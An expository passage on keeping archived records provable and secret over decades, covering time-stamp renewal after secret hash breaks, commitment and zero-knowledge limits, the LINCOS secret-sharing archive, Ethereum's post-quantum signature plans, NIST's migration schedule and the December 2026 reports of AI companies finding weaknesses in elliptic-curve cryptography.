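In the scenario that Geihs works out, the forger's chance of success after t years is at most

12 · t³ · (N · R)² · L · δ.

Here N is the number of records under each root, R the number of roots published each year, L the number of new time-stamping schemes each year, and δ the basic chance of breaking one hash function during its period of use. With N = 2³², R = 365, L = 10 and δ = 2⁻¹⁹², the limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁴ after one year and 2⁻⁸⁴ after a hundred. Extending the calculation to 300 years gives about 2⁻⁷⁹. Reducing N to 2¹⁶ would lower the 300-year limit to about 2⁻¹¹¹, so an archive can make up for the longer period by using smaller trees.

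These results depend on conditions that mathematics cannot guarantee. Authorities must state the time honestly and keep their signing keys secret for as long as the keys are valid, and nobody may alter the public repository. The reader must also know the true break dates, because the checking procedure takes them as given.

### Renewal after a secret break

If an intelligence agency had secretly learned to find preimages for H₁ in 2060, ten years before the public knew, it could have made a false compliance proof in 2062 that matched a genuine time-stamp from 2030, and slipped it into the archive that renewed on time. When that archive renewed all its files in good faith in 2065, the forgery would have gained the same protection as the genuine records.

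The historian's list of break dates gives 2070 for H₁, so every check succeeds. If the historian later learns that the true date was 2060, the renewal of 2065 no longer proves that any of the files date from 2030, even the ones that do.

Governments have used unpublished attacks on hash functions. Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, carried a forged Microsoft signature. Marc Stevens, one of the researchers behind the SHA-1 collision, found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the MD5 collision attack. Other collision attacks on MD5 were already public by then, so Flame doesn't show that anyone broke MD5 before the public knew it was broken, but its makers had clearly done advanced research.

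Gondrom and colleagues acknowledge that an archive may learn that an algorithm has failed only after the fact. They recommend keeping at least two evidence records for each file, using different hash functions and time-stamping authorities with different signature algorithms. A forger then needs secret attacks on both sets of algorithms. An archive can also renew early. If H₂ had been available in 2040 and the archive had renewed with it then, a secret break of H₁ in 2060 would not have harmed the proof from 2030.

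Printed hashes protect records differently. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* points out that its time-stamps involve no signing keys that could expire or leak, and that customers can check them against the published values without the company's service. Someone with a secret quantum computer could forge an authority's signature and produce any number of time-stamps dated 2030, but they could not change the 2030 newspapers held in hundreds of libraries. To attach a false record to a printed hash, they would need a preimage attack, and nobody has published a practical one even for MD5, which is 34 years old.

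Printing a hash in a newspaper does not help if the company could already find collisions when it made the record. The printed hash would be authentic, but it would match two records. A secret preimage attack would also defeat printed hashes, because a forger could find a false record that matches a hash in an old newspaper. Readers also need to consult the printed newspaper or the microfilm, since someone could alter a digital scan.

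If a proof is short enough, an archive could print the proof itself instead of its hash. A Groth16 proof of about 130 bytes is 260 hexadecimal digits, or a few lines of a newspaper, while a 250-kilobyte STARK would fill about 170 pages at 3,000 digits per page. Groth16 belongs to the family of proofs most exposed to quantum computers, which is also the easiest to date in print. The archive would have to print the public statement too, and the company's commitments in that statement would still depend on a hash function or an elliptic curve.

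## LINCOS: records that must stay secret as well as provable

Renewal can preserve a record's date, but Geihs explains that it cannot preserve secrecy in the same way, because once an adversary learns a secret, nobody can undo that. A compliance proof may concern medical files or a company's training data, which can stay sensitive for as long as anyone relies on the proof. An archive's operators therefore have to decide at the start which of its guarantees must hold against any amount of computing power.

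### Why a commitment cannot be unconditional in both respects

No commitment can both hide a record from an outsider with unlimited computing power and stop a company with unlimited computing power from changing it. Suppose a company publishes a commitment c to a record m. If c hides m completely, it must fit other records just as well, so the company could find a random value r′ that opens c to a different record m′. If c fits only m, the company can never change its record, but the outsider can try every combination of record and random value until one produces c. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) point out in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* that the conflict remains even if both properties may fail with negligible probability.

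*Pedersen commitments* hide records unconditionally. In the notation of the Zcash example, they need two public points, [1] and [h], where nobody knows h. To commit to a record m, the company picks a random r and publishes [m + hr]. With arithmetic modulo 101 and h = 7, the record m = 10 and the random value r = 3 give [31]. But r = 91 opens [31] to the record 0, because 7 × 91 = 637, which equals 31 modulo 101. Each record from 0 to 100 has exactly one matching r, so [31] reveals nothing about the record, even to someone who knows h. However, anyone who knows h can open [31] to any record, and Shor's algorithm would find h.

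Publishing [r] as well would reverse the two guarantees. The pair [3] and [31] fits only the record 10, but anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can get 3 from the first point, subtract 3 × [7] = [21] from the second and be left with [10]. Such a pair is an ElGamal ciphertext, a common form of encryption on elliptic curves. In the 1990s, Dominic Mayers and, independently, Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau proved that sending quantum states instead of ordinary data does not avoid the conflict either.

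Haitner and colleagues see an advantage in unconditional hiding because a cheater usually has to break binding while a protocol is still running, whereas an outsider can try to uncover the contents of an unopened commitment decades later. An archive needs binding to last long after the protocol ends, but renewals can extend it. The same paper proves that statistically hiding commitments exist if any *one-way function* (a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert) exists. The construction is complicated, but collision-resistant hash functions give simpler ones, so an archive could keep this design even if it could no longer rely on elliptic curves or lattices.

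### The matching limit for proofs

Compliance statements belong to *NP*, the class of statements that a computer can verify quickly when given a witness. Suppose a system like Groth16 had perfect zero knowledge and also resisted forgers with unlimited computing power. Anyone could then test a statement without a witness by running a fresh setup, keeping the trapdoor, using it to simulate a proof, and checking that proof. If the statement were true, the proof would pass, because simulated proofs have the same distribution as honest ones. If it were false, the proof would almost certainly fail, because even an unlimited forger could almost never make one that passed. This would be a fast test for every statement in NP, and few theorists believe one exists.

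Interactive proofs are less restricted, but results from the late 1980s by Lance Fortnow and by William Aiello and Johan Håstad show that only problems in a class called AM ∩ coAM can have proofs that are both statistically sound and statistically zero-knowledge. For these problems, a powerful prover could use a short exchange to convince an inspector that a true statement is true or that a false one is false. Theorists do not expect every problem in NP to have this property, but nobody has proved that any lack it. Designers therefore make either soundness or zero-knowledge unconditional and let the other depend on some problem being hard to solve.

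### What a later attacker can learn from an old proof

Groth16's zero knowledge is perfect because random numbers mask the three values in its proof, a, b and c. The company computes a from its record and adds rδ, where r is random and δ is a setup secret. Since δ is not zero, every value of a is equally likely, whatever the record. The company masks b in the same way with another random number, and the checking equation then leaves only one possible c. Two companies with different records but the same public statement therefore produce proofs with identical distributions. Under Groth's definition, this holds even if the adversary has the trapdoor (the setup secrets), so recovering it with a quantum computer would not help reveal the record.

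This guarantee depends on the software's random numbers. Programs usually expand a short random seed, and an attacker able to search all the seeds could test guesses about the record. The guarantee also depends on the setup. *Subversion-Zero-Knowledge SNARKs* considers parameters that an attacker has chosen in order to extract secrets. Groth's system stays zero-knowledge in that case, either unchanged or after a change that adds little computation, but only under a hardness assumption. The public statement may also reveal the record, even if the proof does not. If it contains a plain hash of a short or predictable record, anyone can guess the record and compare hashes.

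A STARK is not zero-knowledge unless its designers make it so. Haböck and Al Kindi (2024), in *A note on adding zero-knowledge to STARKs*, found gaps in how Plonky2, Risc-Zero and Triton, three software projects, had handled this. The developers have since closed them, but a patch does nothing for proofs already in circulation. The remedy begins with the random multiple of Z(X) that hides the flags in the quota example. It must have enough random coefficients to cover everything the proof discloses. For each column of the trace, Haböck and Al Kindi require at least

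2d(e·n₁ + n₂) + n₂

of them. Here n₂ is the number of queries, n₁ the number of extra points at which the prover discloses values, e the number of basic field elements in each such value, and d the number of pieces into which the prover splits the quotient. With d = 2, e = 4 and n₁ = 1, a proof with 64 queries needs 336 random coefficients, and one with 189 queries needs 961. Both numbers are tiny beside a trace of a million rows.

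The prover must also add a separate random polynomial before the FRI test. Each round of FRI halves the random part along with the record, so without this mask the last tables could reveal a shrunken version of the record. With both measures, the openings reveal nothing to any adversary. But the file also contains hashes of neighbouring entries, and in a narrow table an entry may be a single 31-bit number, which an attacker can find by trying every possible value. Developers can prevent this by hashing each entry together with a random string. If the string is short, secrecy still depends on the hash being hard to search.

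These steps take effort, and some products described as "zk" long went without them. a16z crypto announced only in 2026, in *Putting the zk in zkVM*, that Jolt, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, supported zero knowledge. In *VEIL*, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues (2026) write that developers usually have to wrap a hash-based proof in a second one that takes a lot of computation or alter every part of the system, and they propose a lighter method.

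Lattice-based proofs can also hide the record statistically. Suppose a prover masks a flag s (0 or 1) by adding a random whole number from −50 to 50. A sum of 51 is possible only if s is 1, and a sum of −50 only if s is 0, so the prover discards these two sums and tries again with a new random number. Every sum from −49 to 50 is then equally likely for either value of s. The commitments in the proof also need enough randomness, or their secrecy depends on Module-LWE.

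### Where "harvest now, decrypt later" applies

Cryptographers call copying encrypted data in the hope of breaking it later "harvest now, decrypt later". a16z crypto says SNARKs do not face this threat, even if they use elliptic curves, because their zero knowledge holds against quantum computers. This is true of systems with statistical zero knowledge, whose proofs leave nothing to decrypt, but false for a proof that was never zero-knowledge. Writers on quantum computing often extend the threat to every archived proof. IPTF's *PQ Threat Landscape* gives Groth16 and PLONK with KZG a "medium" rating for it, and IPTF's guide to proof systems applies the term to any proof whose soundness must hold against a future quantum computer. But an attacker does not need a stored copy of an old proof to forge a new one.

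The mistake could lead a regulator to choose the wrong remedy. Replacing Groth16 with a STARK protects future proofs from forgery, but it doesn't add secrecy, and it would reduce secrecy if the STARK lacked proper masking. Groth16's secrecy doesn't justify keeping it, though. *Towards Native Post-Quantum Private ETH* warns that quantum attackers could steal funds from a private payment system undetected, even if the system's secrets were safe.

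The threat does apply to ciphertexts stored beside a proof. For example, some private payment systems encrypt the payment details to an auditor and prove that the encryption is correct. If they use ElGamal, an attacker with a quantum computer can decrypt every copy, and on a public blockchain the attacker doesn't have to intercept one. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* suggests agreeing on a key with lattice-based encryption outside the proof and proving only that the sender used the key correctly. A dishonest sender could still give the auditor a useless key. The auditor would then decrypt the message to garbage and could report it, but could not recover the details.

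### Splitting a record among servers

LINCOS stores records by *secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979, so that it holds no ciphertext that an attacker could break later. Braun, Buchmann and colleagues (*LINCOS*, 2017) designed it at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the Japanese research institute NICT for records such as genomes and health files, which may need protection for more than a century.

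Suppose an owner wants to store the number 42 on four servers so that any three can recover it. Modulo 101, the owner picks two random coefficients, say 7 and 3, to form

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x².

The servers receive f(1) = 52, f(2) = 68, f(3) = 90 and f(4) = 17. Three points determine a quadratic polynomial, so the first three servers can compute the secret, 3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42. Two servers' values reveal nothing about the secret, even with unlimited computing power, because for every possible secret exactly one quadratic passes through their two points.

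An attacker could still break into one server after another over the years, so *proactive* secret sharing renews the shares. Adding the values of 5x + 10x², which is zero at x = 0, changes the shares to 67, 17, 94 and 96 without changing the secret. Someone who stole 52 and 68 before the renewal and 94 after it would compute 46 instead of 42. But the servers have to delete their old shares, and nobody can prove that they did.

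The shares must also be sent secretly. The owner encrypts each share by adding a random key that is as long as the share and used only once. Claude Shannon proved this method, the *one-time pad*, unbreakable in 1949. LINCOS obtains the keys by *quantum key distribution* (QKD), which sends random bits as faint pulses of light. An eavesdropper disturbs the pulses, so the two ends can detect this and discard the affected bits. Both ends must also confirm each other's identity, but that check only has to be secure at the time of sending.

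### Time-stamping a commitment instead of a hash

The evidence records of RFC 4998 send hashes of documents to a time-stamping authority, and a hash may eventually leak information about a secret record. LINCOS instead works as follows:

1. The owner commits to the record d with a random value r₀ and sends the commitment to an *evidence service*, which obtains a time-stamp on it.
2. The owner splits d and r₀ among the servers.
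3. The evidence service renews the time-stamps when needed, without seeing d.
4. Before the commitment scheme breaks, the owner retrieves d and r₀, commits to both under a newer scheme with a fresh value r₁, has the new commitment time-stamped together with the earlier evidence, and splits everything among the servers again.

To prove the record's age, the owner gives a verifier the record d, all the random values and the evidence. The verifier checks that each commitment and time-stamp was still secure when the next one replaced it. A false share from one server would also be detected, because the reconstructed record would not match the commitments.

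Braun and colleagues' theorem assumes only that each commitment is computationally binding while in use. Geihs, a co-author, later argued that standard techniques are unlikely to prove long-term security from ordinary assumptions of this kind. He added a requirement, *extractable binding*, which resembles the preimage awareness he used for printed hashes. This requirement rules out the case where an owner publishes a commitment first and works out a matching record after the scheme has been broken.

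LINCOS discloses the record to the verifier, so a compliance archive would need one further change. The company could instead use d and the random values as the witness for a new zero-knowledge proof that one record matches every commitment in the chain and obeys the rule.

### The prototype and its costs

The researchers ran LINCOS on the Tokyo QKD Network, with four servers and a threshold of three. They simulated the century from 2016 to 2116, renewing shares and time-stamps every two years and commitments every ten. The evidence for one record grew to about 500 kilobytes, whatever the record's size, and checking it took about 10 seconds on an ordinary computer. The random values added at most 1 kilobyte. Each share is as large as the record, so four servers need four times the space of a single copy, although an archive would probably keep several copies anyway.

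Quantum key distribution (QKD) was the bottleneck. Its links were up to about 90 kilometres long, according to a presentation by Takeoka. They delivered 10 to 300 kilobits of key per second, and passing keys between stations evened out the supply at about 40 kilobits per second. Each renewal used twice as much key as the first distribution because the owner had to fetch the existing shares and send out new ones.

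| Key rate | Time to collect keys for 1 GB | Data that LINCOS can renew every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 kilobits per second (measured) | 2.3 days | 158 GB, or about 195 human genomes |
| 1 megabit per second (expected by about 2022) | 2.2 hours | About 4 TB |
| 1 gigabit per second (long-term goal) | 8 seconds | About 4,000 TB |

A 40-terabyte training set would be about 250 times the measured capacity. But the design requires only a channel with unconditional secrecy, which a courier carrying hard drives full of random keys could provide. QKD also requires trust. The stations that relay the keys can read them, so the network keeps these trusted nodes in vaults.

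The prototype combined this quantum technology with Pedersen commitments modulo large primes and RSA signatures, both of which Shor's algorithm breaks. The simulated schedule enlarges the primes from 2,048 to 6,144 bits by 2116, which would only delay a quantum attacker. Braun and colleagues made the components replaceable, and an archive should now choose hash-based ones. An archive that had started in 2016 and did not replace them in time would keep its secrets, but the owner could make the old commitments match any record.

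### Collusion, lost shares and later systems

LINCOS keeps a record secret only if an attacker never obtains three shares between two renewals. If each of the four servers had an independent 1% chance of leaking its share in each two-year period, the chance of three leaking in the same period would be about 0.06% over 300 years. The record is more likely to be lost. If each server also had a 1% chance of losing its share, the chance of two losing theirs in the same period, which would destroy the record, would be about 8.5% over the same 300 years. Adding a fifth server and keeping the threshold at three would bring both risks to about 0.15%. These figures would be unreliable if the servers shared software, as in the Zcash ceremonies, or if one government had power over all of them.

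The owner is another weak point, since the prototype reassembles the whole record at every renewal. Braun and colleagues wanted later versions to renew shares and commitments without the owner's help. *Long-term secure distributed storage using quantum key distribution network with third-party verification* (2021) demonstrated simpler share renewal and third-party integrity checks on the same Tokyo network. But its renewal method relies on discrete logarithms for integrity, so it too needs replacing before a quantum computer can break them.

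*PROPYLA* (2017) also hides which records people retrieve. Someone running a server who saw a regulator fetch one company's file every day could guess that an investigation was under way without reading the file. Another successor, ELSA, handles large collections of small records by covering many of them with one commitment. In Geihs's test with 12,000 records of 10 kilobytes each over a simulated century, it was about ten times faster than LINCOS.

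Critics object mainly to the infrastructure. *Securing Digital Archiving Systems Against Mass Breaches and Long-Term Security Degradation* calls private channels for secret sharing costly and complex to set up. *Proof in a Bottle* (2026) reduces the work a reserve of secret keys requires later. The owner splits the keys into shares and publishes Pedersen commitments to them, along with dated entries on a public ledger, before quantum computers can break the commitments. The keys then stay secret indefinitely, but a ledger entry made after quantum computers can break the commitments does not protect against a dishonest owner.

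LINCOS keeps records secret however much computing power an attacker has, provided that fewer than three servers collude, but the records' integrity depends on regular renewals. If an archive stopped its renewals in 2050, the commitments would still reveal nothing, but after the next cryptographic break the owner could substitute a different record. The archive's logs would show the missed renewal, whereas three servers that pooled their shares might leave no trace.

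## Two migrations under way: Ethereum and the United States government

LINCOS was a prototype, so its designers could replace a component at any time. Ethereum and the United States government have to replace cryptography in systems that must keep running during the change. The government can order federal agencies to migrate, but nobody can order Ethereum's participants to do so. In December 2026 the government began pressing its agencies to move faster, partly for a reason it has not fully disclosed.

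### Adding signatures together

Ethereum relies on *validators*, participants who lock up a deposit for the right to help run the network. About every six minutes, each of the hundreds of thousands of validators signs an *attestation*, a statement of which recent blocks of transactions they accept. Coratger and Setty explain in *Post Quantum Signature Aggregation* that the network can handle this many signatures because BLS, its pairing-based signature scheme, lets anyone add signatures together.

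In the notation of the Zcash example, a validator has a secret number x and publishes [x]. A hash turns the message into a curve point [h], where nobody knows h, and the signature is x × [h], or [xh]. Take three validators with the secrets 5, 12 and 30, and a message with h = 3. Their signatures are [15], [36] and [90], which add up to [40] modulo 101. Their public keys add up to [47]. The combined signature passes because

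e([40], [1]) = e([3], [47]),

since 3 × 47 = 141, which leaves 40. This check takes two pairings however many people signed. A list of bits accompanies the sum to show who they were, because the network rewards and fines validators individually.

A quantum computer could work out 5 from [5], but it would need a separate run for every validator. A block becomes final only when validators holding two-thirds of the deposits have signed. Google estimates 23 minutes per key for a slightly easier curve, and at that rate one machine would need more than four years for 100,000 keys. The KZG commitments that Ethereum uses for bulk data are an easier target because they all depend on the single τ from the 2023 ceremony.

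### XMSS and leanVM

The proposed replacement for BLS is XMSS, a signature scheme built entirely from a hash function. Johannes Buchmann, one of the designers of LINCOS, published it with two colleagues in 2011. XMSS builds on a method for signing one small number. The signer picks a secret, hashes it 15 times in a row and publishes the last result. To sign the number 5, the signer reveals the result after five hashes. Anyone can then hash that result ten more times and check that it matches the published one.

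A forger cannot undo a hash to turn the 5 into a 4, but can hash once more to turn it into a 6. To prevent this, the signer uses more chains to sign a checksum that falls whenever a number in the message rises. For the message (5, 9), the checksum is (15 − 5) + (15 − 9) = 16. For (6, 9), it is 15, and the forger would have to undo a hash to sign it.

Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, because a forger could combine values from two signatures. XMSS puts the public end values of millions of sets into a hash tree and uses the root as the public key. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, so the slot number can select the set. With 2²⁴ sets, a key would last about six years. A validator would reuse a set only by signing two different messages for the same slot, and Ethereum already punishes conflicting attestations by taking part of the validator's deposit.

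An XMSS signature takes about 3 kilobytes instead of 96 bytes, and XMSS signatures can't be added together. Coratger and Setty describe how proofs could combine them instead. In the *Aggregate* step, a computer collects XMSS signatures from some of the validators, checks them and makes a SNARK showing that they are all valid. In the *Merge* step, another computer combines two of these proofs into one and joins their lists of bits. After enough merging, a single proof shows that every validator marked in the final list has signed. The proof doesn't need to be zero-knowledge, because the signatures are public.

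leanVM is a virtual machine with hash-based proofs that developers are building for this kind of work. It belongs to a redesign called *lean Ethereum*, the subject of a series on the podcast Zero Knowledge. Merging proofs inside a virtual machine is flexible but slow, since the prover must also prove the machine's internal steps, such as fetching each instruction. Coratger and Setty compare this approach with two methods that avoid the overhead. One is Neo, the lattice folding scheme that Setty helped design. The other is WARP, a hash-based relative of folding whose proving time grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

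### The case for using only hashes

Ethereum already needs a secure hash function, because each block identifies the previous one by its hash. XMSS therefore adds no new kind of assumption, but a lattice-based signature or Neo would. In Coratger and Setty's design, the folded result still needs a final proof, for which they suggest hash-based tools. An attacker could then forge the result by breaking either the lattice or the hash, whereas a hybrid would require breaking both. Anthropic's November algorithm lowered confidence in structured lattices, which strengthens the case for WARP or leanVM.

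Relying on hashes alone also concentrates the risk. A virtual machine can run Poseidon, the proof-friendly hash function, as a single fast instruction, which gives designers a reason to build the signatures from it as well. If they do, someone who broke Poseidon could forge both the signatures and the proofs about them, and researchers are still finding new attacks on it.

The proofs also have to reach the Ethereum Foundation's target for proven security before the network depends on them. Under Coratger and Setty's plan, only the final proof goes into the blockchain, so if that proof turned out to be unsound, a later reader would find no individual signatures there to check.

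A hash tree could replace the KZG commitment for bulk data, but it wouldn't prove that the data forms a valid codeword. Participants need that guarantee when they check availability by sampling a few pieces, so a hash-based proof would also have to provide it.

### Who decides, and how old blocks stay checkable

A change of this kind begins as an Ethereum Improvement Proposal. The independent teams that maintain the software agree in public calls which proposals to include in the next *hard fork*, a rule change that everyone has to adopt at the same moment. Operators then choose whether to install the updated software. The Ethereum Foundation pays for much of the research but cannot impose the result, so it cannot guarantee the dates it gives.

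The participants can also disagree permanently. In 2016, after a thief exploited a faulty investment program, most of them adopted a change that returned the money. A minority refused, and their version of the blockchain still runs as Ethereum Classic. The network could split in the same way if people disagreed about whether an attack on BLS was real.

Old blocks will keep their BLS signatures. Once those signatures can be forged, an attacker could sign a false history that branches off in, say, 2025. Ethereum already faces a milder version of this problem, because a validator who has left the network and recovered the deposit has little to lose by selling an old key. A new participant therefore starts from a recent block whose hash comes from a source they trust. That hash commits to every earlier block, as in Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps. The software must keep the old rules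 for reading old blocks, but the old signatures no longer have to be unforgeable as long as the hash functions remain secure.

The bulk data is an exception. Ethereum requires participants to store it for only about 18 days. After that, the blocks retain only a hash of each KZG commitment. Anyone who learns τ can construct different data with the same commitment. Someone who keeps the data longer should therefore record an ordinary hash of it, with a reliable date, before an attacker can compute τ.

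### NIST's schedule

In the United States, NIST sets the cryptographic standards for civilian agencies, and many companies follow them. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), published on October 27, sets out NIST's plan for replacing RSA and elliptic curves. The plan is first to *deprecate* these algorithms, which means that agencies may still use them but must accept the risk, and then to *disallow* them, which means that agencies may no longer use them for the purpose in question. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, notes that the first stage covers every approved key size, so nobody can gain time by choosing a larger curve.

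| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| End of 2030 | Important federal systems use post-quantum key exchange; afterwards NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves |
| End of 2031 | The same systems use post-quantum signatures |
| End of 2035 | All agencies complete the change; afterwards NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves |

An executive order of June 2026, described in Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), sets the requirements for important systems. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the final cut-off. Key exchange comes first because of the "harvest now, decrypt later" threat. These dates are administrative, and an archive that treated 2035 as the date the cryptography breaks would assume that no attack arrives earlier.

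The schedule was five weeks old when NIST announced plans to shorten it. In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards, told organizations to speed up their plans and called for new projections. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) adds that NIST promised to release a more aggressive timetable soon but did not name any algorithm.

### The public statements of December 2026

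NIST's statement followed a week of rumours. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the rumours began on November 25, when Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly holding back major cryptographic results. Four days later Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain, said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice paper and posted a hash of its title. He had not added a random value before hashing, and by the next morning somebody had recovered the title.

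On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the rules for classified and military systems, urged operators of those systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed the disclosures in a joint statement but saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the faster migration in a statement of their own.

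British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but played down the danger. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on December 3 that there was "no immediate threat" (Martin, 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*).

Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that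 nobody has said which standards are affected, or whether the attacks weaken them or break them completely.

### What outsiders inferred

The belief that the attack concerns 256-bit elliptic curves comes mostly from a list in the NSA's guidance, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The agency told operators to look for unapproved algorithms, such as curves other than P-384 and P-521, a signature type called EdDSA, and pairing-based cryptography. The numbers in the names are the curve sizes in bits, so the first example includes P-256, one of the most common curves on the internet.

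Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, noticed that many of the examples rely on groups of about 256 bits and that RSA is missing. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because nobody mentioned any progress in building quantum ones (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

Matishak and Martin report that the NSA did not call the algorithms broken and that none of them is currently approved for the systems in question. These facts weaken the argument from the list, because an agency that only wanted operators to follow its existing rules could have written the same one. The NSA also now permits a widely available hybrid that it had previously advised against, which suggests real urgency but doesn't identify the curve.

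Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. His advice goes further than Valsorda's reading. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken P-256. He stresses that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet attack a real system. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, found similar views among other former officials, who saw preparation for an uncertain future more than a response to a serious break.

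The entry for pairings matters most for compliance proofs because it covers Groth16 and KZG commitments. If Valsorda is right, anyone who has the attack and enough money may already be able to forge both kinds of proof. Even if he is wrong, both remain vulnerable to quantum computers and absent from the NSA's approved list.

### Browsers and P-256

On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced their move away from P-256. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a *certificate authority*, whose own certificate leads back to a root that the browser trusts. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, explains that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject any public certificate chain in which an authority uses a P-256 key. Visitors will see a full-page warning instead of the site. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, though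 nearly all will expire before the deadline. Sites may still use P-256 for their own keys for now.

Google gave no reason for singling out the curve. According to the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), Mozilla's cryptographers wrote that nobody had told them what the discoveries were, but that they were assuming a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used system with ordinary computers. They thought that if a well-funded state had this advance, it could pose an immediate but narrow threat to valuable targets. Mozilla was planning for the worst plausible reading, so its decision does not independently confirm that P-256 is weak.

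### Who can declare an assumption dead

No government body has declared P-256 broken. Neither NIST, which has authority over civilian standards, nor the NSA, which has authority over classified systems, has publicly called the curve unsafe. But Google can end most of its use by public certificate authorities in fifteen weeks, because few websites can tolerate a warning in Chrome. A company that controls a popular program can in practice end reliance on a cryptographic assumption years before the standards body does, without having to publish a reason.

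Google can enforce Chrome's deadline only on systems that depend on Chrome. Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, found P-256 keys in 16 of the 19 roots that secure American caller ID and 21 of the 24 unexpired roots for mobile driver's licences. The body that manages the internet's domain name system plans to generate its first P-256 root key on April 30, 2027, about six weeks after Chrome's deadline. It made that plan before the warnings. A separate authority governs each of these systems, so the same curve can be allowed in one and forbidden in another.

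Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the wrong agencies are informing the public. NIST has said little, while the most useful technical information has come from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. As he understands it, the people who know the details have promised to keep them secret. Ethereum's developers debate their own decisions in public, but they have no way to obtain details that two companies and a government are keeping secret. Mowshowitz reports that Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, criticized how the news came out.

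A court reading an old proof will need a break date, and these authorities may each suggest a different one. If the court relied on NIST's schedule, it could accept signatures made in 2030. Chrome's deadline would be more cautious, and the date of the companies' discovery more cautious still.

### Acting on a secret reason

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding that discovery date, among other details. They say only that they found the weaknesses in recent months, and add that the flaws have always existed, so somebody else may have found them first. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could answer. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws, but he considers it biased towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics.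 He argues that people outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions.

A discoverer could provide evidence without revealing the method. On a 168-bit curve, for example, the known attack takes about 2⁸⁴ steps, which is infeasible. The algorithm in the N/3 rumour would take about 2⁵⁶, which a large company could carry out. The company could hash that day's newspaper to get a random point on the curve and then publish the point's discrete logarithm. Anyone could check the answer almost instantly, without having to trust the NSA. But rival governments would also learn that the attack works and roughly how strong it is.

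Secrecy gives defenders time, though perhaps not much. Schneier notes a report that OpenAI has told its researchers to avoid cryptography. He expects this to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up.

### How people can exploit a hurried change

Zcash's developers hid the fix for their counterfeiting flaw inside a planned upgrade and invented a cover story for the missing transcript. They did this to protect their users, but people who accept urgent changes without an explanation could also accept a deliberate weakness. Soghoian recalls that documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed the NSA had planted backdoors in hardware and standards, so there is some basis for suspecting the agency of introducing such weaknesses.

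The NSA's advice puzzled Schneier at first. Post-quantum schemes are newer and less scrutinized than the ones they replace, so he would have expected AI to find more weaknesses in them. The list of curves persuaded him that the agency was reacting to a specific problem. The lattice results show why his concern about the new schemes still applies. An organization that moved everything to one of them in a few months would have little time to look for mistakes in it.

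Haste also creates openings for ordinary fraud. Hours after the warning, four Bitcoin wallets that had been idle since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer types of address, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. The owners were probably being careful, but a thief who had computed their keys would have produced equally valid signatures, so no one can tell from the blockchain alone who moved the coins.

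A company migrating its own compliance archive may have something to hide. If a regulator orders everyone to replace their commitments within weeks, a company could commit to an edited record and blame any mismatch on the rush. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a proof that the old and new commitments contain the same record, made while the old commitment is still binding. Waiting for public confirmation of a break would therefore be risky, even though acting on rumours wastes money and can cause outages.

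### Hybrids and replaceable components

For key exchange, Google recommends a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. Two computers do one exchange with an elliptic curve and another with the lattice scheme ML-KEM, then derive the final key from both results. An eavesdropper must break both exchanges to read the traffic. X25519 may turn out to be the weaker half because its curve is about 256 bits. But it adds only 32 bytes in each direction, and it would still help if somebody broke ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. Ivezic reports that NIST's final plan confirms a route for certifying such hybrids for government use.

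Signatures gain the same protection only if the verifier requires both the old signature and the new one. A program that accepts either is only as secure as the weaker of the two, and the same is true for compliance proofs.

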